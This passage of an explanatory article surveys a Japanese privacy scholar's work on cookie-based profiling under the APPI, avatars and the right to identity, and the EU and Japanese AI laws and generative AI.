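3. Aya filled in an online questionnaire for the carmaker, which linked her applicant number to a cookie, a small file that identifies her browser.
4. Recruit Career used the cookie to find her browsing history, calculated a score and returned it with the applicant number.
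5. The carmaker looked up the number and saw that the score was Aya's.

Recruit Career argued that it did not need her consent to pass on the score because it could not identify her. At the time, whether a transfer involved personal data depended on whether the sender could identify the person. The PPC found in December 2019 that the company had known its clients could identify the students and had evaded the purpose of the law. The breach was simpler in a later version of the service, which matched applicants through their names and other details, because Recruit Career had failed to obtain valid consent from thousands of them. The company shut the service down in August 2019 after press reports, and the PPC issued recommendations that month and again in December.

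The amendment created a category of "person-related information" (個人関連情報), which includes cookies, browsing histories and location data that do not identify anyone by themselves. A sender that expects the recipient to link such data to a known person must first confirm that the person has consented. Recruit Career would now have to check that Aya had agreed before it returned her score. JIPDEC, a Japanese organisation that works on data protection, describes the earlier use of such data as close to lawless. A 2022 amendment to the Telecommunications Business Act added rules for websites and apps that send users' information to outside parties.

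Ishii likewise presents the change in the law as a response to privacy violations through third-party cookies. She adds that whether a cookie counts as personal information under the APPI still depends on the case. The change partly answers her 2012 question about data that do not identify anyone. The APPI now protects some of these data, but only when someone is about to link them to a named person.

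That leaves much of Aya's problem unsolved. She wants the job, so she may not feel free to refuse. If the carmaker calculated the score from visits to its own website, the new rule would not apply because there would be no transfer. Under the GDPR, the cookie identifier would normally be personal data from the start, and Recruit Career would need a legal ground for the scoring itself. Article 22 could also apply, based on the reasoning in the German credit case, if the carmaker relied heavily on the score when it chose whom to hire.

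### Competition law and platforms

People have fewer alternatives to a dominant social network than a student has to a job site. In February 2019 the German competition authority ruled that Facebook had abused its position by combining users' data from other websites and apps without valid consent. The authority relied on the GDPR to show that the consent was invalid.

Ishii argues that the main privacy value competition law could take into account is a person's consent, choice or control over information. But she thinks the German approach works well partly because the GDPR's strict requirements make a breach easy to find. A Japanese authority that relied on the APPI in the same way would have a weaker case. Japan's Fair Trade Commission took a different approach in December 2019, issuing guidelines that treat the unfair collection of consumers' data as a possible abuse of a superior bargaining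 position. In July 2023 the Court of Justice confirmed that a competition authority may consider breaches of the GDPR if it consults the data protection authorities.

Ishii's interest in the subject goes back at least to 2017, when she was a member of the Fair Trade Commission's study group on data and competition policy. Her later work covers the EU's platform laws and "dark patterns", designs that steer users into choices against their interests. Her research profile cites a Californian rule that invalidates consent obtained through a dark pattern.

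### Advisory posts, the commentary and children's data

Ishii has been an expert member (専門委員) of the PPC since spring 2023. The English version of her profile calls her a commissioner, but the post is advisory and she is not one of the commissioners who run the authority. She joined the PPC's roundtable on personal information policy in April 2025. According to Chuo University, she has also been a member of the MIC's Information and Communications Council since January 2021 and of a Cabinet Office committee that evaluates new technologies since 2021. The university also lists her as a temporary member of the economy ministry's Industrial Structure Council since December 2022, after an earlier term from 2016 to 2018. These posts show that the government seeks her advice, but they don't show that she came up with any particular amendment.

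Her influence on how lawyers read the APPI is easier to see. Her 2021 commentary on the Act, edited with Masahiro Sogabe and Ryoji Mori, is 1,144 pages long. The first volume of the second edition, published in February 2025, is slightly longer than the entire first edition.

In July 2025 she published an article comparing Japan's protection of children's data with that of Europe and the United States. Under the GDPR, children can consent to online services themselves from age 16, but member states may lower the age to 13. American law requires a parent's consent for children under 13. The APPI sets no age, and PPC guidance suggests that a parent should generally consent for children up to an age between 12 and 15. A 14-year-old who joins a video app that relies on consent can therefore agree alone in Sweden but needs a parent's consent in Germany. In Japan, the company has to judge whether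 the child is mature enough to consent.

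## Avatars, generative AI and the AI laws of Japan and the EU, 2021 to 2026

Ishii began to publish on avatars, the figures or machines that represent people, in 2021 as part of Moonshot, a Japanese government research programme. One of the programme's goals is to free people from the limits of body, brain, space and time by 2050. Its "cybernetic avatars" include robots that stand in for a distant operator, three-dimensional figures in virtual worlds, and technology that extends a person's own abilities. A company that has to judge a 14-year-old's maturity usually knows only what the user typed into a form, and it may know even less when the user acts through an avatar.

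She outlined her 2021 article in slides for a symposium, *アバターのプライバシー問題* (2022). She wrote that lawyers are not good at designing rules for a society decades away, so she assumed that the Moonshot society would arrive and looked for hints in current debates. One was whether a machine could be a legal person, as a company is. The European Parliament had been open to the idea in February 2017, although a study for its legal affairs committee had opposed it four months earlier. Ishii thought that stand-in robots and virtual figures could have legal personality. A different question was whether the law could still call someone with technology inside their body a "natural person". She also found that the GDPR's existing rules on profiling did not suit avatars, even though an avatar has to analyse the people around it to act.

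### Whose personality does an avatar express?

An avatar lets people interact without showing their own appearance. A disabled person can move around a virtual world easily, and a job applicant can hide their race or age from an interviewer. Ishii also lists the drawback that people may trust each other less when they cannot tell who they are dealing with.

To explain what the law should protect for avatars, Ishii drew on the constitutional scholar Toshiyuki Munesue, who in 1986 described privacy as the freedom to show different images of oneself in different relationships. For example, a manager may be strict at work and playful with her football team, and neither group needs to know about the other side of her. Ishii suggested in the slides that privacy protects the link between an avatar and the personality its operator wants to express, along with the freedom to form relationships through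 the avatar. She was unsure whether this covered an avatar completely unlike its operator.

In *アバターのなりすましを巡る法的課題*, an article on impersonation published later in 2022, Ishii argued that even an invented image is an aspect of the operator's personality. She also argued that when several people share an avatar, its link to each of them is weaker, so a stranger who misuses it is less likely to violate anyone's identity.

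Ishii cites an April 2021 Tokyo District Court judgment about a VTuber, a performer who appears online as an animated character. The court found that the character reflected the performer's personality because only the performer used it, the voice and movements were the performer's own, and the character talked about real events in the performer's life. Without that last factor, an operator who plays a wholly fictional role would have a weaker case, so the judgment supports only part of her conclusion.

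### Impersonation, private and public

Suppose Emi uses an avatar that looks like her in a virtual world. Ken, another user, could misuse her image in several ways. Ishii takes her categories of misuse from a 2018 article on virtual reality by the American law professors Mark Lemley and Eugene Volokh.

Ken might change how Emi's avatar looks in his own headset, for example by undressing it, without anyone else seeing. Ishii regards this as an infringement because it can distort the relationship between them. But she hesitates to legally require Ken to see only what Emi approves, since enforcing this would intrude on his private life to protect hers. She discusses *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the US Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a man merely for keeping obscene films at home. For now she would leave the matter to the platform's terms of use and to technical limits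 on altering other people's avatars.

The possibility that Ken may treat Emi differently afterwards seems a weak reason to say that his private display infringes her rights, since a daydream could have the same effect. Lemley and Volokh compare such displays to fantasies and diary entries. Ishii's caution about a legal duty seems better founded than her view that Ken has infringed Emi's rights.

If Ken shares the altered image, Emi has a much stronger claim. Japanese courts have usually treated such cases as defamation. In April 2006 the Tokyo District Court convicted a man who had posted "idol collages", which put celebrities' faces on other people's naked bodies. The court accepted that visitors to the site knew the pictures were fake, so the danger to the celebrities' reputations was not very high, but it held that the offence does not require actual damage. In 2020 police arrested two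 men on suspicion of defamation and copyright infringement over pornographic deepfakes, videos in which they had used AI to swap in celebrities' faces.

Ishii doubts that defamation law always fits cases involving false pictures of people. It protects reputation, which may not suffer if everyone knows that a picture is false. The person pictured has still lost control of how they appear, and Ishii thinks a right to identity would sometimes describe that injury better. She also wants courts and scholars to define more exactly when a person's reputation has fallen.

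Finally, Ken might make an avatar with Emi's name and face and label it as a fake. Ishii thinks the label usually prevents a violation, much as it does for a parody account on social media. Virtual reality may be different because it is immersive. Lemley and Volokh imagine a fictional "Eugene Volokh" who makes foolish remarks. People who have met the fictional Volokh might take the real one less seriously, even though they know he never made the remarks. The risk may be greater for someone like Emi than for a celebrity, whose image the mass media have already shaped.

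This is a plausible guess with little evidence behind it. The research Ishii cites on the "Proteus effect" is about how an avatar's appearance changes its user's behaviour. It does not show that a labelled fake changes what other people think of the person it copies.

### A right to identity

Ishii examined the proposed right more closely in *自己イメージの形成とアイデンティティ権* (2023). Besides Munesue's theory, she considered one by Masahiro Sogabe, her co-editor on the APPI commentary. Sogabe proposes a right against false portrayal, for example by a newspaper that misreports an interview or a novelist who invents a private life for a recognisable person. Yuichi Nakazawa, a practising lawyer, goes further and argues that impersonation itself violates a person's interest in remaining the same person in the eyes of others.

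Nakazawa made the argument in court for a client who had been impersonated on an online message board. In February 2016 the Osaka District Court accepted that such a right could apply if people took the false persona for the real person and the victim suffered so much that ordinary life became difficult. But it rejected the claim, partly because there was no common understanding of when impersonation goes too far. In a second case, in August 2017, the same court agreed that the law could protect the interest but did not find the impersonation unlawful in itself. It awarded damages for harm to the victim's honour and misuse of the victim's portrait.

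The main practical argument for the right is that victims could seek an injunction or the impersonator's name before suffering further injury, such as defamation. The main objection concerns free expression. The legal scholar 城内明 warned in 2017 that the right, depending on its definition, could restrict almost any first-person writing online modelled on a real person. He preferred to ask whether the impersonator had used the victim's name or face, or had damaged the victim's honour or privacy.

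Ishii concedes that the right is immature and that Japanese law does not yet recognise it as an independent interest. She argues that it can already justify soft law, such as platform rules, audits and certification, and that it may become enforceable if virtual worlds grow and society agrees that they need hard law. She had also favoured a soft approach to robots in 2017, but here she describes how voluntary rules might eventually be replaced by binding ones.

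Her timetable depends heavily on the growth of virtual worlds. She cites a forecast that the market would grow from about 4.3 trillion yen in 2021 to 79 trillion in 2030. Yet in her slides *AIとプライバシー* (2022) she had listed seven reasons why Second Life, an earlier virtual world, failed, including awkward controls and too much advertising. Deepfakes are a better argument for the right, because they can harm people who have never entered a virtual world.

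Ishii is more cautious about extending portrait rights to avatars. Shin'ichiro Harada argues that an avatar is legally its operator's portrait, whatever it looks like. Ishii replies that portrait rights have always protected a living person's visible body, so such a large extension needs more study. She is bolder about names, and wants the law to stop others from taking the pseudonyms that most people use in virtual worlds.

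The right of publicity also protects celebrities, covering the power of their names and faces to attract customers. The Supreme Court recognised this right in 2012 in a case brought by the pop duo Pink Lady, and derived it from the rights of personality. In a 2004 case about racehorses, it had refused to recognise a similar right in things. Ishii concludes that a famous avatar in the shape of an animal would be hard to protect. A company that uses an actor's likeness to advertise a virtual shop probably violates the right, but it is less clear whether a fan who wears a favourite star's face for fun does too. She returned to AI avatars of celebrities in a 2024 article.

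### Certifying and registering avatars

A right to identity wouldn't help Emi much if she couldn't prove which avatar is hers or find out who copied it. Ishii therefore proposes an identity management system, but she rejects a limit of one avatar per person because it would remove much of the freedom that avatars offer. She mentions a system by the printing company Toppan that records whose face an avatar is based on and whether that person agreed, and uses a digital watermark to show that the avatar is genuine.

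For the institutional side, Ishii borrowed from the AI law that the European Commission proposed in April 2021. Under the proposal, an outside body would examine certain high-risk AI systems before they went on sale. Developers would then enter the systems in a database, monitor them in use and report serious accidents. She suggests that a similar body could check that an avatar belongs to the person who claims it. Japan already has experience certifying companies' privacy and information security, and she does not think a certification scheme necessarily needs a statute.

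She also considers a register of avatars that would let the authorities identify wrongdoers and then punish them, stop their avatars remotely or confiscate their earnings from the virtual world. In December 2022 she presented her work on the misuse of avatars, *仮想空間におけるプライバシー*, to an MIC study group on virtual worlds.

The register conflicts with the theory of privacy Ishii starts from. In Munesue's account, only the individual should see all of his or her images together, but whoever ran the register could link one person's images, such as the strict manager and the football clown. Ishii leaves open who should run it, whether the law should make it compulsory and whether platforms should share it. A safer design would confirm that each avatar has a verified owner but keep the owner's name confidential unless a court ordered its release.

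### The EU AI Act and Japan's AI Promotion Act

The proposal became law in 2024 as the EU AI Act. The Act has 113 articles and 13 annexes, according to an introduction to the text by CRIC, a Japanese copyright information centre. Mizuno (2024), in *Europeanization of data protection law and entry into force of AI Act*, explains that the Act bans AI uses that pose unacceptable risks to fundamental rights, and combines strict rules for high-risk AI with strong sanctions.

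The final Act fits avatars less closely than Ishii's proposal might suggest. Most developers of AI for the Act's listed high-risk uses may assess their own systems without an outside body, and software that only confirms that people are who they claim to be does not count as high-risk biometric identification. The Act is more directly relevant to Ken's fake, because anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, although private individuals do not have to.

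Japan passed its own AI law, the AI Promotion Act, a year later, and it took full effect on 1 September 2025. The law firm One Asia Lawyers notes in *日本の AI 法制* (2026) that only one of the Act's 28 articles is in substance addressed to companies.

| | EU AI Act | AI Promotion Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Mainly providers, who develop AI and put it on the market; also organisations that use it, importers and distributors | Mainly the government; businesses must try to make use of AI and must cooperate with public policy |
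| Prohibited uses | Include social scoring, harmful manipulation and indiscriminate scraping of face images for recognition databases | None |
| High-risk uses | Include recruitment, credit scoring, education and policing; providers must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight | No such category |
| Enforcement | National authorities, and the Commission for general-purpose models | The government can study harmful cases and give guidance and advice |
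| Maximum fines | 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for prohibited uses; 15 million or 3 per cent for most other breaches | None |

The difference would be large for Aya, the student whose job prospects a recruitment site scored. In the EU, software that evaluates job applicants is generally high-risk, so its developer would have to test it and its users would have to supervise it. In Japan, she would rely on the APPI and employment law. The EU Act also partly fills the GDPR gap seen in the hotel robot example, because the Act's duties also apply to developers. These duties help the hotel's guests only if the robot's AI is high-risk or falls under one of the Act's narrower rules.

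Japan sets out the details in non-binding guidelines. The government's AI Strategy Headquarters adopted a guideline on the proper development and use of AI on 19 December 2025, and version 1.2 of the voluntary guidelines for businesses followed on 31 March 2026. One Asia Lawyers warn that companies still need to act despite the lack of penalties, because the guidelines set the standards of conduct in practice. A guideline can influence contracts and a court's view of reasonable care, but it does not give Aya a claim of her own.

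Neither Japan nor the EU has settled its AI rules. In its second basic plan for AI, which the Cabinet approved on 14 July 2026, the Japanese government promised to keep reviewing the legal framework, including the Act. In the EU, most of the rules were due to apply from August 2026. As ARC WATCHING's *AI活用と規制の綱引き* (2026) reports, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the rules on high-risk AI by up to 16 months, after objections from large technology companies and the US government.

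Japanese scholars disagree about how far the country should rely on soft law. In *Perspectives on the EU AI Act and Emerging Technology Regulation* (2024), Kyoko Yoshinaga of Keio University calls the EU's law the first comprehensive and direct regulation of AI. In November 2025, she defended Japan's mix of soft and hard law. The government has already revised the business guidelines, which have the flexibility that Ishii wanted for robots.

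Fumio Shimpo, whose principles for robot law had influenced the ministry's 2016 draft, criticises endless trial and error with soft law in *AI 規正論* (2023), but recognises that many people in Japan oppose outright bans. He therefore proposes technical standards that developers would in practice have to meet to sell AI. A statute would provide the legal basis, a new committee would oversee the system, and a Japanese scheme of conformity assessment would check the products. In her work on avatars, Ishii cites Shimpo's earlier analysis of the EU proposal. Both see certification as a middle way, though Ishii leaves open whether a statute should back it.

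Science Portal's *Recognizing the risks of entrusting our lives to AI* (2026), an interview with Ishii's colleague Susumu Hirano, still describes Japan as having no law that comprehensively regulates AI. Ishii's own view of the Japanese and EU AI laws is not on record. No title in her publication list up to November 2025 names either law, and her comments on the EU's 2021 proposal cannot be taken as an opinion on the final Act.

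### Generative AI and other people's secrets

Both laws leave most questions about personal data to data protection law, and generative AI raises many of them. Developers train these systems on vast amounts of text and images from the internet, and users type in more. In her Chuo University profile, Ishii says that companies offering services such as ChatGPT should not acquire a person's secret information and have a responsibility to explain how they handle data. She published an article on generative AI and privacy in January 2024.

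The word "secrets" comes from the tradition of the right to privacy and does not match the APPI's category of sensitive information. That category includes an old conviction that newspapers reported, which may not be secret, but it omits divorce. Ishii's principle would therefore protect some people whom the consent rule for sensitive information misses, such as the friend who talked about her divorce in front of a home robot.

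It is also hard to apply. A developer that collects billions of web pages cannot easily tell which of them expose someone's secret. A user who asks a chatbot for advice about a friend's divorce reveals the secret without the provider asking for it, and the provider can then only limit what it does next, for instance by deleting the conversation or keeping it out of training.

The PPC addressed part of the problem on 2 June 2023 in *生成 AI サービスの利用に関する注意喚起等について*, a set of warnings about generative AI. It told OpenAI not to collect sensitive information without consent, to remove any that turned up in the training data, and to explain in Japanese why it uses personal information. The last point resembles Ishii's duty to explain, but people can learn little about what is in the data from a statement of purpose. The EU AI Act goes further by requiring developers of general-purpose models to publish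 a summary of the content they used for training.

Masahiro Kurita of Nagoya University describes the problems with consent in *AI・機械学習と個人の権利*. Checking every page for sensitive information, identifying the people concerned and asking each of them might be prohibitively expensive for a developer. If people could withdraw whatever information they liked, the model might become less accurate and produce more false answers. Constant requests could also turn consent into the empty formality that Yamada describes. Kurita does not treat cost as decisive for every right, because a copyright holder's power to refuse and to bargain over payment protects a creator's economic independence.

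These arguments are strongest against asking millions of people one by one, and weaker against a right to object afterwards, which only some people would use. The risk to accuracy also depends on who objects. Leaving out Emi's divorce would barely affect a model's accuracy, but letting politicians remove reports of their misconduct may reduce it more.

On 7 April 2026 the Japanese Cabinet approved a bill to amend the APPI that would reduce the role of consent. The bill does not mention generative AI, but Watanabe, Koshida and colleagues (2026), in *個人情報保護法等改正法案と生成 AI*, expect it to affect the collection of training data, the development and fine-tuning of models, and services for children. Its most important provision for AI would let companies share personal data without consent, and collect sensitive information that is already public, if they used it only to produce statistics or for similar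 work. The government intends this exception to cover AI development that it can class as statistical.

The reasoning is sound for a table of averages, which shows a pattern across many people and reveals nothing about any one of them. Developers who train language models also want general patterns, but the models sometimes memorise and repeat names, addresses and other details from their training data. If a model's output reveals someone's old conviction to a stranger, that person suffers the kind of exposure the right to privacy is meant to prevent, even if the developer only wanted statistics. An exception for training would need to come with a duty to test what the model reveals and a way for people to have it corrected.
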